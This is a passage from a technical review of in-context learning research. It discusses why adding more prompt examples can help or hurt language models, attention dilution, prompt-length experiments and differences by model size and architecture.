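When they replaced all 32 examples, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4 to 56.9 percent for Llama 2 7B and from 98.2 to 66.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In sentences like the edited one, a word such as "wonderful" appears with the opposite label. A model may learn this reversal and apply it to reviews that contain no negation.

The researchers also tried neutral facts about the world as replacements, and these did much less harm than the edited reviews. An example that closely resembles the task can therefore do more harm than an unrelated one. The edited reviews hardly affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models but still hurt the smaller ones.

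The most harmful position for edited reviews also differed between models. With 28 edited reviews, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1 percent when they came last and 72.9 percent when their positions were random. The paper concludes that smaller models are especially sensitive to the examples nearest the question. However, its results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B mostly contradict this. In five of six comparisons, edited reviews did the most harm at the start of the list.

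### Maths examples before science questions

Irrelevant examples can reduce accuracy. In *GRAD*, Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025) trained models to write short examples for each question instead of retrieving them from a fixed pool. For comparison, they gave each model the two most similar examples from a pool of mathematics problems, even when the question was about science. The table shows accuracy in percent with no examples and with the two retrieved ones.

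| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | School science (ARC) | College subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.9 → 67.5 | 71.8 → 27.8 | 38.0 → 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.0 → 74.7 | 76.7 → 30.9 | 50.3 → 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9 → 83.6 | 87.7 → 85.9 | 62.2 → 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 → 76.8 | 83.5 → 73.9 | 49.1 → 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.8 → 83.9 | 91.1 → 90.7 | 48.3 → 48.5 |

Using two maths problems as examples made the 3B models much worse at science questions but barely affected the 14B model. Much of the drop probably came from the answer format, because the maths examples ended in a number while the science questions were multiple choice and needed a letter. On the college subjects, both 3B models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so many of their answers were probably invalid. A 256-token limit may also have cut some answers off.

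The trained models wrote multiple-choice examples for the science questions, which avoids the format problem. The smaller models still did better without these examples on the datasets least like the maths problems used in training. On ARC, one version of the method lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 12 for Qwen2.5 3B, while the 7B and 14B Qwen models stayed within a point of their zero-shot scores. Gabouj and colleagues suggest that small models treat such examples as noise. But each model used examples written by a model of its own size, so the small models may have done worse because their examples were worse.

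### Why the next retrieved example tends to be worse

When retrieval fills a prompt with the k examples most similar to the question, the k-th is by construction no more similar than any before it. If similarity is a good guide to usefulness, each further example is less likely to help and more likely to mislead. With uⱼ as the chance that the example ranked j is useful and mⱼ as the chance that it misleads,

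score(k) = score(0) + Σ (uⱼG − mⱼH)

where the sum runs from the first example to the k-th, G is the number of points a useful example adds and H is the number a misleading one takes away.

In this invented pool of 32 examples, G and H are both 2 points. The last two columns give the total gain after adding all the examples down to each row.

| Similarity rank | Useful | Misleading | Change per example | Total gain, most similar first | Total gain, random selection |
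|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 90% | 5% | +1.7 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 5–8 | 70% | 10% | +1.2 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 40% | 20% | +0.4 | 14.8 | 5.8 |
| 17–32 | 20% | 30% | −0.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

With retrieval, the score peaks at 16 examples because the best matches come first and only poor ones are left to add. Under random selection, every example has a 40 percent chance of being useful and a 22 percent chance of misleading the model. Each therefore adds about 0.36 points on average, and the score keeps rising up to 32 examples. The two methods must reach the same score at 32 because both prompts then contain the whole pool.

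The same ranked examples can produce different score curves in different models. A model's score peaks at 8 examples if a misleading example lowers it by 6 points instead of 2, but rises up to 32 examples if a misleading example lowers it by only half a point.

The sum leaves out interactions between examples. Useful examples may repeat each other, which flattens the performance curve sooner, and correct examples may outweigh a bad one. With random selection, performance can still fall as examples are added if repetition shrinks the gains from useful ones while the harm from bad ones stays the same.

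In *The Limits of ChatGPT in Extracting Aspect-Category-Opinion-Sentiment Quadruples* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to find each opinion in restaurant and laptop reviews, what it was about, which category that belonged to and whether the opinion was favourable. With retrieved examples, performance improved up to 20 examples for restaurants and 30 for laptops, then fluctuated. They attribute the fluctuation to the later examples being too different from the question.

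They also compared ways of choosing examples. Random selection worked better than retrieval with BERT, an older language model, on the restaurant reviews, which had 13 categories, but worse on the laptop reviews, which had 121. With fewer categories, a random example is more likely to be relevant. Matching words with TF-IDF worked better than both methods.

*Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Guo and colleagues that, if an example's noise grows with its distance from the question, only a limited number of retrieved examples can help a model whose weights don't change.

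A larger pool would provide a good test of whether falling relevance or prompt length causes the peak. If every example had nine close variants, the first poor match would appear at about rank 160 instead of 17. The peak should then move to a higher count if falling relevance causes it, but stay where it is if prompt length does.

### Better examples at the same count

If poor examples cause a decline, replacing them with better ones at the same count should raise the score. The score should also peak at a higher count, or not peak at all. *From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports several tests of this, mostly on 16 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Each example included reasoning written by the model under test.

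One comparison tested two versions of a 75-example prompt, both with reasoning written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one version, the model wrote the reasoning without seeing the answers, and the researchers kept it even when it led to a wrong answer. In the other, the model saw the right answer first and wrote reasoning to reach it. Average accuracy was 74.1 percent with the unchecked reasoning and 78.7 percent with the guided reasoning, which did better on 11 of the 16 tasks. Using only the examples that Gemini had originally answered correctly gave 79.6 percent, with fewer examples.

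Wan and colleagues also estimated how much each example contributed. They tested random subsets, fitted a statistical model to the scores and ranked the examples by their estimated effect. On a geometric shapes task, about 10 top-ranked examples worked at least as well as 30 bottom-ranked ones. On another task, fewer than 20 did almost as well as all 42. Larger random subsets are more likely to include the influential examples, which could explain part of the usual gain from larger prompts.

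The gap between good and bad examples may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers appear to have used the same validation questions to rank the examples and to plot the results. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) calls this kind of bias the "winner's curse".

The BRIDGE method searches for a high-scoring subset of the examples, somewhat favoring smaller ones. It then prompts the model with that subset to write new reasoning for the full set, and repeats the process. On separate test questions, the first search raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average accuracy from 79.6 to 82.1 percent. Most of the gain came from one task, tracking shuffled objects, where accuracy rose from 62.3 to 95.8 percent. The average gain on the other 15 tasks was about 0.4 points.

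Similarity was a poor way to find those examples. When the researchers retrieved examples by similarity instead, Gemini's average was 78.6 percent with 10 examples, 78.4 with 25 and 79.1 with all of them. This counts against the marginal-relevance argument, at least for these tasks. All the examples for a task came from that task, so even the least similar may have been relevant enough.

Rewriting the examples gave results closer to the prediction. On the object-tracking task, adding more of the original examples lowered Gemini's accuracy, but adding more rewritten ones did not, so the content of the examples probably caused at least part of the decline. Wan and colleagues often saw performance keep improving with more examples in translation into languages with little available text, where the examples are usually reliable. This also fits the prediction, but models have more to learn about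 such languages, which could also explain the improvement.

Rewriting did not help every model. After two rounds, the researchers compared a prompt containing all of a model's rewritten examples with one containing only a selected subset. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | All rewritten examples | Selected subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.2 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.1 | 86.3 |
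| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Mistral Large | 82.8 | 88.5 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 59.2 | 70.1 |

Claude and the Gemini models did slightly better with the full set of rewritten examples, while both Mistral models did much better with the subset. On object tracking, Mistral Large scored 57 percent with the full set and 100 percent with the subset. Some of the rewritten examples may still have been misleading, or the longer prompt may have lowered the Mistral models' scores. Selecting a subset changes both the content and the length of the prompt, so this comparison cannot separate the two causes.

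## What extra length costs

The longer prompt may have hurt the Mistral models even if every rewritten example was sound. Each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in the prompt, so every added token leaves less for the others.

### How attention gets diluted

If sᵢ is the score for how well token i matches the current one, the softmax function gives that token this share of the attention:

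share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

To see what adding examples does, treat each example as a single token and suppose that only one of them helps with the question. Its score is 4 points above the scores of the other k − 1 examples, which are all equal. Its share is then

e⁴ / (e⁴ + k − 1)

Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the useful example gets 89 percent of the attention when k = 8, 46 percent when k = 64 and 10 percent when k = 512. Its score stays the same, but at 512 examples nine tenths of the head's output comes from examples that don't help. Researchers call this attention dilution.

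To keep its 89 percent share of the attention among 512 examples, the useful example would need a lead of about 8.3 points instead of 4. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that if a constant fraction of the tokens score within a fixed distance of the useful token, the useful token's share shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows. To prevent that, its lead has to grow by about 0.7 points each time the prompt doubles in length. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), this dilution was the main reason that models got worse at finding documents in prompts of around a million tokens, although simple changes to the attention mechanism substantially reduced the decline.

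The one-useful-example calculation probably exaggerates the problem for in-context learning. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Share of attention on useful examples | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One useful example, lead of 4 | 89% | 46% | 10% |
| One useful example, lead of 8 | 99.8% | 98% | 85% |
| One example in eight useful, lead of 4 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Dilution has little effect at these lengths on a model that scores the useful example further above the others, so two models can respond very differently to the same prompt. If useful examples are added as fast as useless ones, their combined share of the attention doesn't fall. In the news task, twenty business stories with 4 percent of the attention each can support the answer "Business" as well as one story with 80 percent.

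One attention head can also concentrate on a single example while another averages over all of them, and a head's scores can change with the prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) measured how evenly certain heads spread their attention over 3 to 10 examples, on a scale from 0 (all on one example) to 1 (perfectly even). When the model interpreted the examples in context, evenness fell by 0.08 to 0.15 on average, because attention moved from ambiguous examples to unambiguous ones.

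### Attention taken from the question

The examples also compete with the question itself. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, made this the explanation for declining scores in long prompts. Earlier theorists had shown that in-context learning is formally equivalent to fine-tuning, which usually improves with more data, but they had left out the softmax to simplify the algebra. Without it, the examples add their contribution and leave the question's untouched. With it, a head's output becomes

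output = (1 − λ) × (output from the question alone) + λ × (output from the examples alone)

λ = E / (E + Q)

where E is the sum of exp(s) over the tokens of the examples and Q is the same sum over the tokens of the question. If each example adds a tenth as much as the whole question, the question keeps half of the attention with 10 examples and 9 percent with 100.

Yuan and colleagues checked this on LongChat 7B, a model with a 32,000-token window, using a task that involves counting how many times the letter A appears in a set of candidates. The average attention on each token of the question fell as they added examples. They then kept the number of examples at 100 and added blank spaces after each one. Attention to the question fell again, and so did accuracy.

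Attention shares must add up to 1, so a fall in attention is almost inevitable as the prompt gets longer. The blank-space test is more important evidence because it adds length without adding information. But a later experiment on multiple-choice questions found that blank spaces were an unusually harmful filler. If the same is true here, the test is weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary examples.

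The proposed remedy, FocusICL, has two parts. It hides the lowest-scoring tokens of the examples, up to 40 percent of all tokens. It also splits the examples into batches that cannot attend to one another, places each batch directly before the question, and combines the results. The question's share of attention is then an average of its shares within the batches, so it no longer shrinks as the number of batches grows.

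Across five tests, FocusICL raised average accuracy from 51.3 to 56.1 percent for LongChat, from 59.2 to 62.4 for Vicuna 7B and from 81.1 to 83.1 for Llama 3 8B. Averaged over the three models, hiding tokens added 1.3 points and batching added 2.0. For Llama 3, choosing the number of examples that worked best on separate data achieved most of this gain, raising average accuracy to 82.5 percent. On school mathematics, where too many examples had lowered Llama 3's accuracy by nearly 5 points, FocusICL beat that simpler method by only 0.7 points.

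These gains are consistent with the idea that diluted attention hurts performance, but they don't prove it. Batching keeps attention on the question, but it also keeps every example close to the question and stops the examples from influencing one another. It also resembles averaging the results of several short prompts, which could help even if dilution did no harm. Salim and colleagues mention dispersed attention as only one plausible explanation for why translation scores leveled off in their work.

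Yuan and colleagues also suggest that models peak at different numbers of examples because weaker models need more help to understand a task. Of their three models, LongChat had the lowest scores and usually needed the most examples to reach its peak. But weaker models don't always need more examples. Llama 3.2 3B was among the weakest models in Tang and colleagues' experiment, and it did best on the larger dataset with no examples.

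### Putting the attention back

A more direct test would raise the question's share of attention and change nothing else. *MateICL* (Ahmed, Wenbo and Liu, 2025) comes close to this. It builds on parallel context windows, a method that splits the examples into several windows, each as long as the model can handle. The model processes the windows separately, and the question then attends to all of them. *MateICL* multiplies the attention on the question's tokens by a number b, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. With nine windows, b is 5, which would raise a share of 10 percent to 36 percent.

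The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for the first LLaMA 7B on seven classification tasks, with 30 random sets of examples per task.

| Method | 1 window | 3 windows | 6 windows | 9 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel windows | 79.7 | 80.7 | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| MateICL | – | 82.1 | 83.3 | 83.0 |

On TREC, the question-sorting task, nine windows hold 621 examples. Accuracy was 41.2 percent with plain parallel windows and 90.7 percent with MateICL. The two methods see the same examples and differ only in how much weight they give the question, so too little attention to the question must have caused most of the drop in accuracy with plain windows.

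It is less clear whether the same thing happens in an ordinary prompt. Parallel windows reuse the same position numbers, which did not occur in the model's training, so the collapse may be specific to them. Performance also plateaued after the attention was restored, with three times as many examples adding only about a point.

Newer models gained much less from the extra weight. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the comparison with windows of 4,096 tokens, it raised average classification accuracy by 8.0 points for LongChat, 1.4 for Llama 3 8B and 0.3 for Qwen2 7B. They had chosen b by searching for values that worked well on classification tasks. On MMLU's college-level questions, the extra weight lowered LLaMA 7B's accuracy with six windows from 41.7 to 38.5 percent, so too much attention to the question can evidently hurt accuracy too.

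### Length or competition

If dilution causes the harm, the harm should depend on how much attention the added text takes from the rest of the prompt, and a thousand tokens with very low attention scores should do almost no harm. Two experiments led to opposite conclusions about this.

Earlier research focused on where information sits in the prompt. In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* reported that models use information best at the beginning or end of a prompt and often miss it in the middle, where most of a long list of examples has to go. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effect of position. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the very start, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler before the question.

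With essays added to the prompt as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2 percent. Whitespace filler also lowered accuracy. Even when the whitespace came first and the evidence was next to the question, accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B.

Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the evidence and the question 30,000 token positions apart. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points on every task for both models. Llama's fell by 21 points on MMLU and by 50 on a coding test. Masked tokens receive no attention, so dilution can't be the cause. The researchers attribute the drop to the positions themselves, which models learn to handle unevenly in training.

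Three commercial models were tested with only whitespace as the added text, and most of their drops were smaller. GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. Many of Claude's MMLU answers were probably unreadable, because its apparent loss of 68 points would leave it at about 15 percent on four-option questions, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

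Yinuo Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking is a poor way to isolate length. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters for the code. The filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of similar statements, some about other things and some giving the river a different code. Only Qwen2.5 1.5B was tested on neutral text of up to 32,000 tokens.

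| Filler | Reasoning and knowledge questions | Looking up a code, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible neutral text | MMLU: 59.1% → 57.5% at 4,096 tokens (Liu) | 96–99% correct at 32,000 tokens |
| Whitespace | MMLU: 59.1% → 36.0% at 4,096 tokens (Liu); drops of at least 7 points at 30,000 (Du and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Masked filler | Drops of 8 to 50 points at 30,000 tokens (Du and colleagues); 11 to 18 on MMLU (Liu) | 48–54% correct at 32,000 tokens |
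| Rival statements | Not tested | 11–21% correct at 8,000–32,000 tokens |

Masking the neutral text lowered the score by about 46 points, although the same text did no harm when left unmasked. Liu suggests that masking creates long gaps between positions, which never occur in training. One of Du and colleagues' own results is consistent with this. Llama's score on the coding test fell 50 points with masked filler and only 19 with whitespace.

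The masking results are therefore weak evidence that length alone does harm. But Du and colleagues also found large drops with visible essays, which don't obviously compete with a mathematics problem. Liu did not test visible text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because neutral text is nearly harmless when a small model has to retrieve information, while some kinds of filler do harm when a model has to reason.

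Liu also measured the share of attention that stayed on the right statement. Across about 126,000 trials, that share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much performance the models lost, while length explained at most 8 percent. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, performance barely changed until the share fell to about half its usual value, then dropped steeply. If examples behave the same way, dilution would leave performance steady over a long range and then cause a sudden fall, at a length that differs between models.

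### From looking up a code to following examples

Some of the harm from rival statements was unavoidable. When one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7350, nothing in the text indicates which is right, so any reader has to guess. With one rival, a reader can at best give the right code half its original probability, and with six rivals, a seventh. Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse. One rival made the right code about 4 times less probable, and six or more made it about 30 times less probable.

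Correct in-context examples seldom contradict each other so directly. They are more like the statements about other things, which share the layout of the evidence but have a different subject and answer. Those statements had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed between 97 and 100 percent in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens with no rival code for the river. Longer prompts always contained rivals, so the experiment doesn't show whether hundreds of statements about other things would eventually lower accuracy.

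The lookup task also depends on finding one sentence, whereas most in-context learning depends on a pattern that many examples share. The finding about rivals therefore applies best to prompts with conflicting examples and to questions that only one or two examples can help with. It applies poorly to tasks like Clinic-150, where each category has several examples and scores kept rising.

### Answering the wrong problem

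*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length using worked examples instead of filler. The paper is mostly about programs that write prompts automatically, but it also investigated why examples hurt Ministral 3 8B on competition mathematics. The model scored 87.5 percent without examples. The table shows how it did with long worked solutions, either chosen at random or retrieved for their similarity to the question from a set of harder problems.

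| Examples | Average prompt length in tokens | Accuracy | Gave an example's answer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

One retrieved solution did as well as three random ones of the same total length. Adding two more retrieved solutions tripled the length and lowered performance by 42 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that excessive length may have contributed to the drop, since the retrieved examples were not harmful in themselves.

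The last column suggests a more specific failure, in which the model solved the wrong problem. With three retrieved solutions, nearly nine tenths of its errors were answers to one of the examples. Among the remaining responses, accuracy was about 74 percent, not far below the 80 percent for the shorter prompts, so the model could still do most of the mathematics. Too little attention to the final question could explain the errors, though nobody measured the attention. A clearer marker before that question might have prevented many of them.

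Gemma 4 E4B's results on the same test were quite different. Its accuracy was 67.7 percent with no examples, 77.9 percent with three random ones and 74.1 percent with three retrieved ones. Gemma often did not put its final answer in the required box, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing the format.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prompt length from that of example quality. They rewrote each of 318 problems into a closely related one that could be solved the same way, and used the rewritten problem as an ideal example. A single ideal example clearly improved accuracy. They then lengthened the prompt by either repeating the ideal example or adding unrelated problems. In both cases, accuracy rose at first but later fell below the score with no examples.

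The experiment with repeated examples shows that good examples can become harmful in large enough numbers. The researchers take the drop in performance as proof that length alone can cause harm, because the quality of the examples never changed. But each copy also gives the model another problem it might answer by mistake, and the researchers had removed every pair in which the example and the question shared an answer, so copying the example's answer was always wrong. Isolating the effect of length would require keeping a single ideal example and padding the prompt with ordinary prose.

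### Many short examples or a few long ones

Users with a limited number of tokens can choose between a few long examples and many short ones. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) grouped examples by length and filled each prompt from a single group. On Beat the AI, a reading test with questions written to fool computers, the shortest examples (48 to 84 tokens) worked best for all six models when prompts could have up to 4,000 tokens. Qwen3 30B had an F1 of 56.4 with no examples, 63.0 with four of the longest and 67.9 with 51 of the shortest. The 51 short examples used nearly twice as many tokens as the four long ones, so at this scale a longer prompt did not hurt performance when the extra length came from more examples.

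Results differed on Natural Questions, which uses whole Wikipedia articles. The shortest examples had at least 500 tokens, and the limit was 30,000. The four models tested did best with 6 to 16 of these, in some cases leaving most of the space unused. With examples of 2,300 to 3,200 tokens, Gemma 3 4B did best with only one and generally got worse as the prompt grew, while the other three models levelled off or fluctuated.

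Perez and colleagues attribute this to diluted attention and to the difficulty of finding evidence in the middle of a long prompt, but they did not measure either. A tenth example article may also add little to a model's ability to extract an answer from the eleventh. On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the two groups of shorter examples gave the best results for five of the six models, though often by a small margin.

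### Which declines length could explain

Whether dilution and distance are plausible causes of a decline depends on the length at which scores start to fall. In Tang and colleagues' requirements task, four models' scores fell after about 300 words of examples. The smallest amount of masked filler that Du and colleagues tested was much longer, at 3,750 tokens, and most of the models in Liu's study handled 4,000 tokens of neutral text without trouble. Length alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the decline in Tang's task, and poorly matched or ambiguous examples are a more likely cause.

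Length is a more plausible cause of the decline in code translation. The Gemini models did best with 25 examples, or about 22,000 tokens. Their prompts with 625 examples had about 550,000, far more than either padding experiment used. A direct test would keep the best 25 examples and add neutral text until the prompt was as long as the one with 625. If the share of programs that compile fell by the same amount, length would explain the decline, whereas if the share stayed at its peak, the cause would be the other 600 examples.

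## Model size, attention design and long-context training

Padding a prompt with neutral text could show whether length hurts the Gemini models, but not why another model might handle the same prompt better. Researchers have attributed such differences to model size, attention design or the length of the training texts. Most of the evidence is correlational because it comes from comparing released models that differ in several ways at once, rather than from controlled experiments that change one property and keep the rest fixed. Some explanations are untested conjectures.

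### A threshold at 8 billion parameters

Tang and colleagues suggest that a model may need about 8 billion parameters to use examples effectively. They point to Gemma 3 4B, whose performance declined as they added examples, and to the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 95 and 48 percent on PROMISE with the best number of examples for each. The 3B model recognised 98 percent of the functional requirements but only 24 percent of the non-functional ones, so it was labelling most requirements as functional.

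The paper's own curves don't fit a threshold. On PURE, Mistral 7B kept improving although it is below the threshold, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which the paper lists at 175 billion parameters, peaked early. Gemma 3 4B scored 93 percent on PROMISE at its best number of examples, level with GPT-4o. The two Llama models also differ in more than size, because Meta trained the 3B model by distillation, teaching it to imitate a larger model. The evidence for the threshold is therefore correlational and weak.

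### One family from 2B to 235B

Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested five sizes of Qwen3-VL, which accepts both images and text. The prompts contained 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples, each an image with a question and its answer. For every task and nonzero count, the researchers drew ten fixed sets of examples, balanced the answers within each set as far as possible, and gave the same sets to every model. This design avoids the single set of examples and the missing labels that weakened Dwivedi and Soni's experiment.

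The models had to identify the number of an animal's legs, its colour, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faced, or the position of one object relative to another. Of the 1,160 realistic images, 650 were ordinary and 510 showed something unusual, such as a peacock with three legs. A model that answers "two" because it remembers that birds have two legs gets the ordinary peacock right and the altered one wrong.

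Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from 0 to 16 examples for the ordinary and altered images combined.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +6.0 | +6.0 | +20.7 | +18.1 |
| Colour | +1.5 | +6.0 | +11.5 | +10.4 |
| Shape | +3.6 | +5.3 | +9.8 | +14.4 |
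| Direction | +7.2 | −3.5 | +6.7 | +15.2 |
| Relative position | +0.1 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +8.2 |

The average gain over the five tasks is about 4 points for the 4B model, 3 for the 8B, 10 for the 32B and 13 for the 235B. The gain doesn't jump at 8 billion parameters, and the 8B model lost 11.5 points on the altered direction images, where the 4B model gained 8.5. If the gain jumps at some size in this family, it does so between 8B and 32B.

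The large models gained mostly on the altered images. Sixteen examples raised the 235B model's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32B model gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The examples seem to have led the models to answer from the image, since examples that only showed the answer format should have helped about equally with both kinds. In the Bayesian account, this is task retrieval, in which weight moves from "recall how many legs a peacock has" to "count the legs in the picture".

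This helps to explain why the best number of examples doesn't simply fall as models get larger. A large model that already does a task well may stop improving after a few examples, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B did on Clinic-150. But when a large model's default behavior is wrong for the task, it can gain more from examples than a small model, because it can do the task once the examples show what the task is.

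Examples helped less when the underlying ability was unreliable. When counting legs on altered animals, the gains were smaller for four or five legs than for fewer. The researchers also made 450 images of 8 to 16 simple shapes, so that memory of animals could not distort the counts. Sixteen examples improved counting for some numbers of shapes but worsened it for others, such as 10 and 15.

Larger models were also more sensitive to bad examples. When the researchers shuffled the answers among 32 examples of simple drawings, the 235B model's accuracy fell to 57.5 percent, from 81.1 percent without examples. The 2B model's accuracy only fell from 63.7 to 63.4 percent, so it apparently made little use of the answers. Size therefore increased both the gain from good examples, which raises the best number of examples, and the loss from bad ones, which lowers it.

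### What the examples changed

To trace the effect inside the models, Wang, Wu and colleagues matched the vector for each piece of an image to the words closest to it. For the three-legged peacock, some pieces matched "peacock", which leads to the remembered answer, and others matched "leg", which leads to the visible one. They then blocked selected pieces, so that the model could not attend to them while it answered. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL 32B, in percent:

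| Prompt | Counting legs | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1 | 80.3 | 86.4 |
| No examples, random pieces blocked | 28.2 | 83.8 | 79.2 |
| No examples, misleading pieces blocked | 46.3 | 95.3 | 92.6 |
| 16 examples | 54.4 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| 16 examples, useful pieces blocked | 24.3 | 68.2 | 73.8 |
| 16 examples with blank images | 28.4 | 76.2 | 81.5 |

With no examples in the prompt, blocking the misleading pieces gave much of the benefit of 16 examples, and on colours it did slightly better than the examples. Since the model and the questions stayed the same, this is controlled evidence that the remembered answer caused many of the errors. Blocking the misleading pieces also beat the random version on all five tasks, for both this model and Gemma 4 31B.

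The blank images were a test of whether the prompt's format and length alone would raise accuracy, but they lowered it by 4 or 5 points. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of length, because each blank image also came with an answer that had no basis in the image.

The blocking experiments used only large models, so they can't show why small ones gained less. Differences in attention may help explain it. With 16 examples, the 4B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL both moved attention away from the misleading pieces, but the extra attention per useful piece was about twice as large in the 32B model.

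### Small models that collapsed

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested four other model families, at roughly 4 and 30 billion parameters. The table shows how the models' accuracy on simple drawings, in percent, changed when the number of examples went from 0 to 16.

| Family | Shapes, small model | Shapes, large model | Counting, small model | Counting, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4B, 32B) | 100 → 99.9 | 100 → 100 | 88.1 → 82.1 | 93.8 → 95.5 |
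| InternVL3.5 (4B, 38B) | 99.2 → 99.2 | 98.3 → 99.8 | 92.5 → 85.2 | 63.8 → 89.1 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B, 31B) | 90.8 → 94.9 | 100 → 98.9 | 63.8 → 65.6 | 54.4 → 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 32B) | 98.3 → 54.5 | 98.3 → 100 | 87.5 → 26.7 | 84.4 → 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5 (4B, 27B) | 100 → 49.8 | 100 → 97.2 | 95.0 → 23.3 | 95.6 → 94.6 |

Two of the five small models collapsed, and none of the large ones did. Small size may make a collapse possible, but it isn't enough to cause one. On the realistic images, Qwen3.5 4B improved with four examples but had declined at 16, while the 27B version kept most of its gains.

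The researchers suggest that long prompts may have caused the collapse, because 16 or 32 examples with images can take a prompt past 100,000 tokens. With 32 examples, that would require more than 3,000 tokens per image, which seems high for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. The other small models received the same examples, and their performance did not collapse.

The spread of the scores suggests a different problem. On shapes, Qwen3.5 4B averaged 49.8 percent over the ten sets of examples, with a standard deviation of 47.2 points. This is possible only if the model scored about 90 percent or more with at least one set and 10 percent or less with at least one other. Guessing among six shapes would score about 17 percent, so the model did worse than guessing with at least one set. The scoring program accepted only answers in curly brackets, so answers in the wrong format could explain scores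 this low. If that happened, the decline reflects how certain examples changed the form of the answers more than how well the model could see.

Qwen3.5 also has an unusual design in which, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), only one layer in four uses ordinary attention. The others use linear attention, which needs less compute. This could affect how a model handles many examples.

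### Three ways to remember examples

A model with full attention, the standard kind, can attend directly to any earlier token. It stores vectors for all of them, so its memory use grows with the prompt. A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent W tokens. Older text can still influence the output because the vectors for tokens inside the window already carry information from earlier tokens, picked up in lower layers. A stack of D such layers can pass information across roughly D × W tokens.

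Linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba keep a recurrent state instead, a block of numbers whose size never changes. The model updates the state at each token and then discards the token. In the simplest version, with one update per example,

new state = α × old state + (1 − α) × new example

When α is 0.9, the latest example makes up 10 percent of the state, the tenth most recent 3.9 percent, and the fiftieth less than 0.1 percent. This weighting reduces random errors in the examples about as much as an equal average of 19 examples would, whether the prompt contains 50 or 5,000. Mamba adjusts α for each token, so it can retain some items longer.

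| Design | What remains of an early example | Likely curve at large k |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | All of its vectors | Rises while examples are useful, but dilution may eventually lower it |
| Sliding window | What later tokens absorbed from it | Levels off once the examples outgrow the window |
| Recurrent state | A fading share of a fixed-size summary | Levels off, sooner if single examples matter |

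These are predictions about the memory alone. A window or a fading state can also lose an instruction at the start of the prompt, which could make performance fall as examples are added.

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, analysed when each design does better on a task with a hidden linear rule. When the model only has to pool evidence from the examples, the simplest recurrent model does slightly better than the simplest attention model. Both weight each example only by how far back it is. The attention model does best when it weights a window of recent examples equally, and the recurrent model does best when it gives older examples gradually less weight, which is closer to the ideal weighting. Attention does better when the model has to find one relevant item by its content, and the recurrent models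 in this analysis need an exponentially larger width to match softmax attention on that task.

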